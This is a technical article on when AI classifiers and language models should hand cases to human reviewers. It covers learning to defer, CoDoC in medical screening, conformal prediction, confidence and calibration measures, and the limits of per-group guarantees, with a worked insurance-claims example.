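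Suppose "approve" has a 75% chance of being right, "refuse" has a 25% chance, and the reviewer has a 92% chance. Their shares of the total are then 39%, 13% and 48%, so the claim goes to the reviewer, who has the largest share.

This loss doesn't include the cost of a review, but Mozannar and Sontag explain how to add it. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the cost of deferring as a weighted penalty when the expert is wrong, plus a fixed cost for consulting them, which matches the cost rule above.

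Leaving out the cost of review can make a method look better than it is. In one test, Mozannar and Sontag simulated an average human annotator from about 50 people's labels for each image. Their best system was right on 96.3% of images. A simpler method, which trains separate models to estimate the AI's confidence and the expert's and then compares the two, was right on 95.1%. But the best system escalated 48% of the images and the simpler method 21%, which is about 23 extra reviews for each additional error prevented. At the insurer's prices, those reviews would cost 345 to avoid a loss of 100.

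The new loss had a larger advantage when data were scarce. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who knew five of the ten classes, it reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for the simpler method. Mozannar and Sontag attribute this to training one network instead of two.

Learning to defer can also send fewer cases to human review when it accounts for the AI's uncertainty. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) applied this to the diagnosis of fluid around the lungs in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*. Their method deferred 36% of patients instead of 69%, with the same F1 score of 0.96 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms).

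#### The data it needs and the effect of staff changes

Each training case needs its features, the right answer and a person's decision. The right answer must come from a source other than that decision, or the person will appear never to make mistakes. An insurer's records may also contain human decisions only for the claims it escalated, and those decisions are poor evidence of how well people would judge the rest.

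The fitted rule reflects the strengths of the people whose decisions are in the data. If the insurer's flood specialist leaves, the rule will keep sending flood claims to the replacement, who may be worse at them than the AI. The insurer would have to collect the new person's decisions and refit the rule. Madras and colleagues suggest that data from many decision-makers could produce a rule that works for new ones, because people tend to make similar mistakes. That is more plausible for a large pool of general reviewers than for a small team of specialists. Changing teams were still a research topic when *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* appeared in 2026.

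### CoDoC: fitting the rule to an existing medical AI

Hospitals often can't retrain a diagnostic AI they have bought, because of regulation or the manufacturer's rights. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system that leaves the AI unchanged and learns when to send a scan to clinicians based on the AI's confidence score.

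CoDoC needs three facts about each past scan: the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis, such as a biopsy result. It estimates how the scores are distributed among patients with and without the disease, separately for those the clinicians judged positive and negative. From these four distributions, it calculates whether the AI or the clinicians do better at each score, using a weight that sets the balance between missed disease and false alarms. It then escalates cases whose scores fall where the clinicians do better. The insurer's table above makes the same comparison with four bands, while CoDoC uses smooth curves. Smoothing is important when disease is rare, because many different cut-offs can fit a small number of positive cases equally well. The UK breast-screening data used to fit the rule had only 243 cancers among 12,169 cases.

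The table shows results for breast screening. Each cell gives sensitivity (the share of cancers found) followed by specificity (the share of women without cancer who were cleared).

| Who reads the escalated scans | Clinicians alone | AI alone | CoDoC, tuned for sensitivity | CoDoC, tuned for specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, two readers and an arbitrator if needed | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 95.1% | 68.3% / 96.9% |
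| UK, first reader only | 62.7% / 92.8% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 72.6% / 91.8% | 64.4% / 96.5% |
| US, one reader | 50.0% / 88.0% | 48.3% / 86.3% | 56.9% / 87.5% | 50.0% / 91.2% |

Dvijotham and colleagues report that in the UK programme, where two people normally read every scan, CoDoC reduced clinicians' workload by 66% and false positives by 25% while finding as many cancers. The specificities in the table imply a smaller reduction in false positives, of about 20%.

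The study also describes a version that escalates to a single reader as more accurate than double reading, with only 15% of one reader's workload. But this version found 64.4% of cancers, while double reading found 67.6%, a difference of about 13 of the 414 cancers in the test data. The study's statistical tests allowed a loss of up to five percentage points before counting a result as worse. A screening programme might not accept missing more cancers in exchange for fewer false alarms.

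For tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5–15% with three of five commercial AI systems. With the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues found that no rule based on the confidence score could have produced a significant improvement. A hospital therefore has to check whether its own AI and clinicians make different enough mistakes for CoDoC to help.

All these results come from past decisions that clinicians made without the AI, and Google DeepMind (2023) calls the medical settings hypothetical. In actual use, clinicians would receive only the scans that CoDoC escalated, and their error rate on those might change.

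### Assigning cases to several experts without retraining

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) uses conformal prediction sets to choose among several experts. If the set contains one answer, the AI's answer stands. Otherwise, the system sends the case to the expert who has been best at distinguishing between the answers in the set. If the set contains "pay in full" and "pay in part", for example, the claim goes to the handler who is best at telling those two apart.

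The measure for expert k, called segregativity, is

ς_k = (past cases expert k got right, among those that count) / (past cases that count),

where a past case counts if both the right answer and the expert's answer are in the current set. This has an odd consequence. A handler who wrongly refuses half of all valid claims but never confuses full with partial payment would score 100% in the example, because the wrongful refusals don't count. The problem disappears if handlers have to choose an answer from the set.

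Adding an expert requires only a set of their past decisions on cases with known right answers, without refitting the rule for the other experts. The experiments used 140 cases per expert for skin lesions and 800 for everyday images.

Bary and colleagues compared the method with four versions of learning to defer. They used CIFAR10-H for everyday images, with labels from 2,571 people, and HAM10000 for skin lesions, with nine simulated experts whose accuracy ranged from 14% to 80%. The table shows the results with ResNet-18, one of the three image classifiers they tested.

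| Data and method | Accuracy | Escalation rate | Labels per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday images: AI alone | 91.7% | 0% | none |
| Everyday images: best single expert | 98.9% | 100% | none |
| Everyday images: best learning to defer | 99.6% | 100% | 50,000 |
| Everyday images: conformal method | 99.2% | 49% | 1,500 |
| Skin lesions: AI alone | 81.2% | 0% | none |
| Skin lesions: best single expert | 80.6% | 100% | none |
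| Skin lesions: best learning to defer | 89.2% | 15% | 8,000 |
| Skin lesions: conformal method | 89.6% | 39% | 840 |

On everyday images, the conformal method halved the number of reviews and lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy. On skin lesions, it escalated more than twice as many cases for almost the same accuracy. With DenseNet-161, it escalated 32% of them, compared with 7% for the best version of learning to defer. Bary and colleagues explain that their method used a weaker classifier, because the one used in learning to defer was trained for longer.

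They also report that the method needs up to 91.3% fewer labels than learning to defer. That figure comes from everyday images, where the method uses 1,500 labels and learning to defer needs roughly 17,200 to match it if the classifier is trained from scratch. If learning to defer starts with a trained classifier, it needs about 11,400, so the method uses 87% fewer.

The conformal method assumes that an expert is equally good at all cases with the same right answer. If a claims handler assesses partial payments well for cars but badly for houses, the method would miss the difference, whereas learning to defer can detect it from the features of the claim. The conformal method's coverage guarantee applies only to the AI's prediction sets, not to the final decisions. In the experiments, Bary and colleagues tuned α for the highest accuracy, using cases that the experts had labelled.

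### When reviewers' time is limited

The cost rule treats each claim separately, which is correct only if the insurer can always buy another review at the same price. If it has a fixed number of reviewers, reviewing one claim leaves less time for others, so the insurer has to rank claims by how much a review would help.

Suppose the insurer's staff can review 1,200 claims. If they start with the AI's least confident claims, they review all 800 in the 0.60 band and 400 in the 0.75 band. At the reviewer error rates given earlier, this prevents 80 + 68 = 148 errors. Reviewing the whole 0.75 band instead prevents 204 errors. If some claims take longer to review than others, the insurer should rank them by errors prevented per minute, weighted by the cost of each error.

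With several reviewers, the insurer also has to decide who gets which claim. Let z_ik be 1 if claim i goes to reviewer k and 0 otherwise, let t_ik be the time it would take, and let T_k be the reviewer's available time. The insurer chooses the assignments that maximise

Σ_i Σ_k z_ik · (1 − p_i − h_ik),

where each claim goes to at most one reviewer and Σ_i t_ik · z_ik ≤ T_k for every reviewer.

The best assignment may not give every claim to the person who is best at it. Suppose a senior handler errs on 5% of flood claims and 4% of motor claims, while a junior handler errs on 30% and 8%. There are 100 claims of each kind, and each handler has time for 100. The senior handler should take the flood claims and the junior handler the motor claims, which gives 13 errors, compared with 34 for the opposite assignment.

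Bary and colleagues' method does not limit how many cases each expert receives, so an expert it selects often could get more than they have time for. Bary and colleagues describe two versions of learning to defer that do account for workload. DeCCaF keeps each expert's cases within their capacity and treats some errors as more serious than others. Probabilistic Learning to Defer includes workload limits in training and can also learn from cases that some experts have not labelled.

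Claims also arrive throughout the day, so the insurer has to decide whether to use a reviewer's time before it knows which claims will come later. It could send a claim to a reviewer only when the expected benefit exceeds a minimum, which it sets from past demand and raises when the queue grows. But if the insurer has certified a confidence threshold for a target risk, the guarantee would no longer apply if it let the AI decide claims below that threshold on a busy day.

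### Prediction sets that a person and an AI build together

In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) have a person list the plausible answers to a case, then let an AI remove some and add others. A person has to work on every case, so the method doesn't replace a rule for deciding which cases to escalate. An insurer could use the method for claims it has already escalated.

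Let H be the person's set, C the final set and Y the right answer. The method has two requirements:

- P(Y is not in C, given that Y is in H) ≤ ε. This limits what Noorani and colleagues call counterfactual harm, where the AI removes a right answer that the person had listed.
- P(Y is in C, given that Y is not in H) ≥ 1 − δ. This makes the AI supply a right answer that the person missed, at least some of the time.

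Noorani and colleagues proved that the smallest sets that meet both requirements use two cut-offs on the AI's nonconformity score, one for answers the person listed and one for all others. They find the cut-offs by dividing the calibration cases according to whether the person's set contained the right answer, then applying split conformal prediction to each group. If the person's set misses the right answer in 4% of cases, only about 40 of 1,000 calibration cases can be used to find the second cut-off.

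One test used blurred or noisy images with 16 possible labels, and based its sets on real people's answers. At the highest noise level, the people's two most common labels included the right one for 80% of images. The joint human-AI sets included it for 90% and averaged 1.49 labels. The AI's own sets averaged 1.65 labels at about the same coverage.

In a medical test with simulated doctors, the quality of the AI mattered more. The doctor's top diagnosis was right for 71% of patients. With GPT-5, the joint sets contained the right diagnosis for 91% of patients and averaged 1.59 diagnoses. With the weaker GPT-4o, they contained it for 90% of patients but averaged 2.84 diagnoses.

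The limit on harm holds on average over cases where the person's initial set contains the right answer, and it requires exchangeability. It applies to the set the person receives, not to their final choice. If a doctor starts with only the correct diagnosis, receives a set that adds a wrong one, and chooses the wrong one, this would not count as harm.

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, extended the method to conversations in which the person and the AI revise their sets several times. The user defines what counts as harm. It could mean that the AI omits a right answer that is in the person's current set, or one that the person has listed at any point. After each problem, the system learns the right answer and adjusts its cut-offs. Over T problems, the share with harm is at most

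ε + (1 + η) / (η · T),

where η controls the size of the adjustments. With ε = 5% and η = 0.1, the limit is 16% after 100 problems and 6.1% after 1,000.

This bound holds however people behave and however the problems change, but it is weaker than the earlier one in that it limits harm as a share of all problems, not just those where the person had the right answer. If people have the right answer in 60% of problems, the AI can omit that answer in up to 8.3% of those problems and still meet a long-run limit of 5%.

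The bound doesn't limit how often people abandon a right answer either. When people counted shapes in images with one version of the AI, they abandoned a right answer in 35.3% of trials where the AI's set omitted it and 5.1% of trials where the set included it. The method also requires the right answer after every problem, but an insurer may not discover it for months, if at all.

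## Does confidence separate right answers from wrong ones?

A calibrated score can be useless for deciding what to escalate. If the insurer's AI scored every claim 0.898, its overall accuracy, the score would be calibrated, but staff with time to review 2,000 claims would have to pick them at random. They would find about 204 of the AI's 1,020 errors, compared with 620 using the four score bands from the earlier example.

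The Brier score shows what a constant score lacks. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy divided it into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and the observed share of right answers, so a calibrated score has a reliability of zero. Resolution measures how much the share of right answers varies from one score to the next. Uncertainty is μ(1 − μ), which depends only on the AI's base error rate. Of the three, only resolution helps the insurer choose which claims to escalate. The insurer's uncertainty is 0.0916. The constant score has no resolution, so its Brier score is also 0.0916. The four bands have a resolution of 0.0131, which lowers their Brier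 score to 0.0785.

Recalibration does little for a score that lacks it. Take temperature scaling when there are two possible answers. If the network's raw outputs for them are z₁ and z₂, its confidence in the likelier one is

1 / (1 + exp(−|z₁ − z₂| / T)).

For any positive temperature T, confidence rises with the gap |z₁ − z₂|, which does not depend on T. So a claim with a wider gap has higher confidence than one with a narrower gap, whatever temperature the engineers choose.

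With three or more possible answers, the order can change. Suppose the AI assigns probabilities of 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19 to the possible outcomes of one claim, and 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 to those of another. At T = 2, the top probabilities become 0.47 and 0.52, so the second claim now ranks higher. Whether the new order is better depends on the data, because engineers choose T to improve the probabilities, not the ranking.

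### Measures of ranking

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a score that carries no information and 0.80 for the insurer's four bands.

AUROC doesn't measure how often the AI is wrong. Two AIs with the same AUROC can need very different amounts of human review if one makes three times as many errors. AUROC also counts all errors equally, even though a wrongful refusal does more harm than a small overpayment.

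The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, depends on accuracy. It is the selective risk averaged over all acceptance rates, and for the insurer it is 3.6%. Its weakness is that selective risk divides the errors by the number of accepted cases, so one error makes the risk very high when the AI accepts only a few cases. With 10,000 claims ranked by confidence, an error at the very top adds about 14 times as much to AURC as an error in the middle.

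Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed a measure without this division. They average the share of all cases that the AI both accepts and gets wrong, and call the result AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. An error at the top of the ranking then counts only twice as much as one in the middle. If a is the AI's accuracy,

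AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½ · (1 − a)².

The insurer's AUGRC is 2.3%. An uninformative score would give 5.1%, and a perfect ranking 0.5%. Under the formula, better accuracy and better ranking each lower AUGRC, which is not true of AURC.

Traub and colleagues found a real case on the CIFAR-10 photographs where AURC rated one method above another that had better accuracy and better ranking. A few very confident errors, out of the better method's 446, raised its AURC sharply. Those photographs were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC was partly measuring mistakes in the data. When the researchers compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them.

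AUGRC can still mislead a user who has already chosen a target error rate. Suppose an alternative score divides the insurer's claims into bands of the same sizes, with error rates of 3%, 4%, 30% and 49%. Its AUGRC is 2.2%, slightly better than the original score's. But with a 2% target, the insurer can accept 5,000 claims using the original score and none using the alternative, because even the alternative's best band has a 3% error rate. Traub and colleagues suggest averaging over only part of the curve when some acceptance rates are irrelevant. An insurer with a set target can just compare how many claims each score lets it accept.

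Selective risk is a poor guide when one answer is rare. If 1% of claims are fraudulent, an AI that answers "no fraud" every time has a 1% error rate. It meets a 5% target without escalating anything, but finds no fraud. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, faced this problem when they used AI to find rarely recorded events in Texas police reports of road crashes. They set a target for precision, the share of flagged records that contain the event, and worked out how many flagged records a person would have to read to reach it.

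### The minimum escalation rate

The base error rate and the target risk together put a floor under the escalation rate, whatever score the system uses. Suppose the AI decides a share A of all cases and meets its target α. Its errors on those cases are then at most αA of all cases. People receive the remaining 1 − A, and the AI was wrong on at most all of them. These two amounts have to cover every error the AI makes, so

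μ ≤ αA + (1 − A), which gives 1 − A ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

With a base error rate of 10.2% and a 5% target, the insurer has to escalate at least 5.5% of its claims. That minimum of 548 claims is enough only if the AI was wrong on all of them. With its actual confidence scores, the insurer has to escalate 2,000 claims, or 20%, because the AI was right on 1,380 of them.

The actual escalation rate depends on the share of escalated answers that are wrong. If that share is e and the selective risk is exactly α, the escalation rate is (μ − α) / (e − α). For the insurer, e is 31%, so the escalation rate is 20%. When a claim can only be approved or refused and the probabilities are accurate, e cannot exceed 50%, because the AI would have given the other answer if it were more likely. The insurer's lowest possible escalation rate is then 11.6%, about twice the general floor.

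The next table shows how the escalation rate depends on AUROC, for the insurer's base error rate and a 5% target. It assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and it does not account for sampling error in the calibration data.

| AUROC | Escalation rate needed |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 94% |
| 0.70 | 52% |
| 0.80 | 24% |
| 0.90 | 10% |
| 1.00 | 5.5% |

An AUROC of 0.60 is better than chance, but people would still have to do almost all the work. The AI's accuracy matters as much as how well its confidence ranks its answers. If the AI were wrong on 30% of claims instead of 10.2%, the insurer would have to escalate 82% of them at an AUROC of 0.80.

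### Complex methods against plain confidence

Researchers have proposed many replacements for the softmax score. Some methods train a network with an extra "abstain" answer, and others, such as SelectiveNet, train a second output that decides which cases to accept. A third group keeps the classifier's training unchanged and uses a different score, such as the average confidence of several networks. Earlier comparisons covered at most seven methods and ten datasets, mostly of images.

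Pugnana and colleagues tested 18 methods on 44 image and tabular datasets. They measured error rates, whether each method kept to the acceptance rate the user had set, which classes it rejected and how it handled unfamiliar data. No method was best overall, and most differences between methods were not statistically significant. Plain softmax confidence is therefore a sensible default, particularly since it works on a model that is already trained. One method could still do much better than the others on a particular dataset, so an organisation with enough labelled cases has reason to compare a few.

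Medical imaging may be an exception. Hong (2026), in *DEGRE*, trained a small network to predict errors from an ensemble's average confidence and how much its members disagreed. On twelve medical benchmarks, AURC was on average 68.2% lower than with a standard ensemble. AURC weights confident errors so heavily, though, that a handful of them could account for much of this improvement. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* treats whether a single model's confidence can match an ensemble's in medical imaging as an open question.

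#### Chest X-rays that the AI hands back

Yesil (2026), in *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors*, describes a study in *Scientific Reports* of an AI that returns unclear findings to radiologists. The model, the datasets and the rejection method match those in a preprint by Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*. A neural network gives the probability p that an X-ray shows each of four conditions, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. The system then computes the entropy of each probability,

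H(p) = −p · log p − (1 − p) · log(1 − p),

and escalates when it is too high. Entropy peaks at p = 0.5 and falls steadily on either side, so for a yes-or-no finding it ranks cases exactly as plain confidence does. The preprint's entropy limit of 0.58 for an enlarged heart corresponds to a confidence of about 73%.

The preprint's results were mixed. The table shows them for X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. Here AUC measures how well the network distinguishes X-rays with a condition from those without it, counting only the cases it decides.

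| Finding | AUC before | AUC after | Escalation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 68.7 | 70.9 | 25% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 80.9 | 78.6 | 46% |
| Fluid in the lungs | 69.1 | 67.9 | 29% |
| Consolidation | 73.3 | 68.0 | 43% |

AUC fell for three of the four findings, even though the system escalated between a quarter and nearly half of the predictions. The F1 score, measured at a single threshold, rose for all four. Aperstein and colleagues attribute the drops in AUC to differences between this collection and the others.

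The published version's results are more favourable, but it uses a different measure and a different rule. The preprint's system escalates an X-ray only if the network is uncertain about all four findings, while the published version decides each finding separately and reports balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. According to Yesil, escalating 30% of predictions raised balanced accuracy by 0.07 to 0.09 on the same collection and cut balanced error by 25–36%. The notes to a revised manuscript from June, ApartsinProjects' *Selective Multipathology Chest X-Ray Classification via Rejection Mechanisms (R3)* (2026), give a wider range of 0.04 to 0.09 and report that the benefit also appeared on two other collections.

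The score separates easier findings from harder ones, but Yesil's figures imply that the balanced error on the findings the AI kept was still between 12% and 27%. A hospital that wanted a 5% error rate would have to escalate far more than 30% of findings or use a more accurate model.

### Getting a confidence score from a language model

An image classifier assigns a probability to each class, but a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. There are five common ways to turn this output into a confidence score.

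Token probability measures confidence using the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote, or the token margin, which is the gap in probability between the most likely token and the runner-up. It requires almost no extra computation where the developer exposes these numbers. However, the probability of a sentence also depends on its wording. A model may put nearly all its probability on answers that treat a claim as valid, but split that probability between "approve" and "pay in full".

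Stated confidence is a number the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. It works with any model, but it is generated text like the rest of the answer. Rafe and Das note that its calibration depends on how the question is phrased and that it tends towards overconfidence. In a 2022 variant, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues had a model propose an answer and then took the probability it assigned to that answer being true.

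Agreement across samples, or self-consistency, means asking a model the same question several times and measuring how often its answers match. This multiplies the computation needed, and it misses any mistake the model makes every time. Different models can also share a mistake, as they often did in Wang and colleagues' debates between models.

Semantic entropy refines this by grouping the sampled answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are, so "12 March" and "March 12th" count as the same answer. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the entropy is −Σ p_k · log p_k. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of zero. If one of the ten has a different meaning, the entropy rises to 0.33.

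A probe is a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. It needs only one run of the model per question, but training it requires labelled answers and access to the model's internals, and most commercial models don't provide that access.

#### Measurements on open models

Kotte (2026) compared several of these scores in a single-author preprint, *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, using six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Ministral families. The models picked out names in text, answered factual questions, took multiple-choice exams and extracted data into JSON, a structured format. The table gives averages across models. For the name and JSON tasks, the error rate is an average loss, since an answer can be partly right. The floor is the minimum escalation rate for a 10% target.

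| Dataset | Base error rate | Floor | AUROC, token margin | AUROC, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names: CoNLL | 36% | 28% | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Names: Few-NERD | 54% | 49% | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Names: WNUT | 48% | 42% | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Facts: TriviaQA | 44% | 38% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Facts: Natural Questions | 80% | 78% | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Exams: science subjects | 52% | 46% | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Exams: humanities | 33% | 26% | 0.53 | 0.67 |
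| JSON extraction | 3% | 0% | 0.82 | 0.73 |

The token margin barely separated right answers from wrong ones on the name and exam tasks. Agreement between repeated answers did better on every dataset except JSON extraction. It did best on factual questions, where a model that is guessing tends to give a different answer each time. Semantic entropy scored about 0.5 on most tasks, but Kotte grouped the answers by exact wording, and the method depends on grouping them by meaning.

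The models were also badly overconfident. Their average confidence ranged from 74% to 97% across tasks, while their error rates ranged from 3% to 80%, and they were most overconfident on the tasks they most often got wrong.

Kotte combined the scores using weights fitted on separate data, but this raised AUROC by an average of only 0.004. Bachar and colleagues' combined score did much better on text, perhaps because it included the model's "inconclusive" answers, which carry information that token probabilities and agreement may lack.

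#### Why so few configurations passed

Kotte then asked how often a confidence threshold could be certified with a failure probability of 10%. The study covered 179 combinations of model, dataset and score, each at four targets of up to 20%, or 716 configurations. It used fixed-sequence testing with three bounds in turn.

| Bound | Configurations certified |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding, which uses only the average loss | 51 (7.1%) |
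| Empirical Bernstein, which also uses the variance | 72 (10.1%) |
| Betting, which updates after each case | 80 (11.2%) |

None of the certified configurations exceeded its target on the test data, but most were easy to certify. With the betting bound, 72 of the 80 certified configurations were among the 88 whose loss varied little from case to case, and on JSON extraction the models met the target without escalating anything. Even with a 40% target, the best bound certified only 28% of the combinations on name tasks, 19% on exams and 13% on factual questions.

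Kotte's explanation, that base error rates far above the targets made the floor high, is only part of the answer. With a floor of 28% on CoNLL, people must take at least 28% of the cases, but a good score could still certify the other 72%. The score failed to do this mostly because it ranked the cases poorly. A score with an AUROC of 0.54 has no region where errors are rare enough, so no threshold can pass. Kotte's analysis includes this effect as an "ordering gap" on top of the floor, although Kotte plays it down in the discussion and says that the score does not determine the difficulty.

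The testing procedure also made certification harder than necessary. It started at the strictest threshold that accepted at least 20 calibration cases. But for a 10% target, even if every answer is right, the Hoeffding bound needs 150 accepted cases, the Bernstein bound needs 71 and the betting bound needs at least 49. If a score's strictest threshold accepted 40 cases, all of them right, the score would fail under all three bounds, and the procedure would stop before testing looser thresholds. The exact binomial bound needs only 22 cases, but it applies only where each answer is simply right or wrong. Some of the failures may therefore be due more to the test than to the models.

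Larger models had lower base error rates, which helps with both problems. On CoNLL, the 72-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 24%, which lowers the floor from 28% to 16%, and Kotte could certify it at a 25% target. Most of these models date from 2024, and stronger current ones would presumably pass more often on the same tasks. But people will give stronger models harder tasks, and a low error rate on old tests doesn't show that a model's confidence can be used to identify its remaining errors.

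#### Commercial models in 2026

*Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy (2026)* reports that filtering out answers with high semantic entropy raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the radiology questions it still answered from 51.7% to 76.3%. For the newer GPT-4.1, accuracy rose only from 54.8% to 63.8%. The formula for the floor implies that GPT-4o left at least 32% of the questions unanswered, and GPT-4.1 at least 14%. About a quarter of GPT-4o's remaining answers were still wrong, as were more than a third of GPT-4.1's.

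Some newer products offer confidence as a main feature. In September 2026, TypeSafe released Jev, a model that writes no text. It picks from a list of options the user supplies and gives each one a probability. TypeSafe says these probabilities are calibrated, but Islam (2026) points out in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* that the company's stated standard for calibration was the predictions of larger models, not the right answers.

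Rafe and Das compared Jev and two leading language models with 2,416 human judgments of the crash reports. Jev had an F1 score of 0.908. One language model scored 0.059 higher, and the other was statistically indistinguishable from Jev. Jev's probabilities ranked the records well but were not calibrated. One language model was also miscalibrated, while the other was well calibrated without any correction. Calibration therefore varied by model rather than by type of model, so a user has to check each one. Recalibrating Jev on the human labels cut its calibration error by a factor of 3.3.

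Islam, an engineer at the software company Verne, had Jev sort 1,232 messages from bank customers into 77 categories. Jev was right on 79.5% of them, and its average confidence was 88.1%.

| Jev's confidence | Share right |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (41% of messages) | 97.5% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 44% |

The error was the opposite of the one on the crash reports, where, as Islam notes, Jev's probabilities were not extreme enough. A correction fitted to one task could therefore make the scores worse on the other. However, fitting a correction on local data took few labels. Temperature scaling with 50 labelled messages cut the typical calibration error from 0.092 to 0.059, and 400 labels cut it only to 0.058.

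The ranking was useful but well short of ideal. With a target of 95% accuracy, the bank would have to escalate 40–42% of the messages, whereas a perfect ranking would escalate only 16%, given Jev's base error rate of 20.5%. The scores also rule out an error target below about 2.5%, because 41% of the messages share the top score of 1.0 and a threshold has to accept all of them, including the errors, or none. On 6.2% of messages, Jev gave the right category a probability of exactly zero, so a reviewer who saw only the options Jev considered possible would not find it.

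### Tests that reward guessing

The problems with stated confidence may come partly from how developers test and train their models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues argued that most tests reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right averages 0.2 points by guessing, so developers who select models on such tests favour those that always answer.

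Kalai and colleagues proposed stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with a probability p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t),

which is positive only when p is above t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. This is Chow's rule turned into a marking scheme, with "I don't know" taking the place of a review that costs nothing.

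A developer can also reward the stated confidence directly, with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. If a model is right with probability p and states a confidence of c, its expected penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c². This is lowest at c = p, so the model scores best by stating its actual chance of being right. Because the Brier score includes resolution, a model also scores better by telling its likely errors apart from its other answers than by stating its average accuracy every time. For the insurer's AI, though, the gain is small. Stating 0.898 on every claim gives a penalty of 0.0916, and the four bands lower it only to 0.0785, although they would triple the number of errors that reviewers find.

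## Does an average guarantee protect a particular case or group?

A guarantee that holds on average can leave one group of cases with far more errors than the target allows. Suppose nine-tenths of the insurer's claims are for motor accidents and one-tenth are for floods, and it wants 90% set coverage. If the prediction sets contain the right answer for 95% of motor claims and 45% of flood claims, average coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, even though more than half of the sets for flood claims miss the right answer. The average also depends on the mix of claims. If floods rose to a fifth of all claims and coverage for each kind of claim stayed the same, average coverage would fall to 85%.

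The usual conformal guarantee is marginal, which means that it averages over all cases. A conditional guarantee makes the same promise for each input x:

P(Y is in C(X), given that X = x) ≥ 1 − α,

where X is the case, Y the right answer and C(X) the prediction set.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) point out in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that, under a marginal guarantee, a doctor's forecasts could be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25. Bounds on selective risk are also marginal, because they average over every case the AI decides.

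### Why no method can protect every case

Without further assumptions about the data, a method can guarantee coverage for every input only by returning sets that rule out almost nothing. Vovk (2012) proved in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* that such a method must include each possible answer with probability at least 1 − α, the target coverage. With four possible answers and a 95% target, the average set contains at least 3.8 of them. If a claim can only be approved or refused, each answer has at most a 5% chance of being left out, so on average at least 90% of claims get a set containing both answers. The insurer would have to escalate all of those claims, however good its AI was.

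A finite sample can't rule out a small group of unusual cases. Suppose one claim in a million belongs to a group where the right decision is always "refuse". With 10,000 calibration claims, there is a 99% chance that none belongs to the group, and the data then look just as they would if the group didn't exist. A method that often leaves out "refuse" for similar claims would also leave it out for this group, where "refuse" is always right. Any claim could belong to such a group, so a method that protects every claim can rarely leave out any answer.

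The proof applies only to inputs that have no chance of recurring exactly. A claim form with three yes-or-no questions, for example, has only eight possible inputs, so the insurer could calibrate each one separately. Researchers can also get closer to conditional coverage by assuming that similar cases have similar answers, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would be easier to meet, namely 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases, however the group is defined. One way to meet it is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. At most 0.5% of all sets then miss the right answer, so even if every miss fell in one group, at most 5% of that group's sets would miss. Barber and colleagues proved that when the answer is a number, such as a repair cost, no method that meets this guarantee can produce much narrower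 ranges. This approach is impractical for the insurer, which already has to escalate every claim at a target of 99%.

*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) notes that researchers have proved similar limits on estimating the average or median outcome for a given input.

### Calibrating each group separately

Users can get guarantees for groups they choose in advance. Mondrian conformal prediction divides the calibration cases into categories and calculates a separate cut-off for each. If cases are exchangeable, the prediction sets in each category miss the right answer with probability at most α. Vovk gives the example of a method with a 5% error rate that is wrong for 10% of men and no women. Separate cut-offs would bring the rate for men down to 5%.

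Separate thresholds are most useful when groups differ in ways the confidence score doesn't reflect. Suppose 280 of the 300 errors in the insurer's 0.90 band are on the 1,000 flood claims. With a separate threshold for each type of claim, the insurer could send these flood claims to people and let the AI decide the motor claims. This would raise the escalation rate from 20% to 30% and lower the selective risk from 5% to 1.7%.

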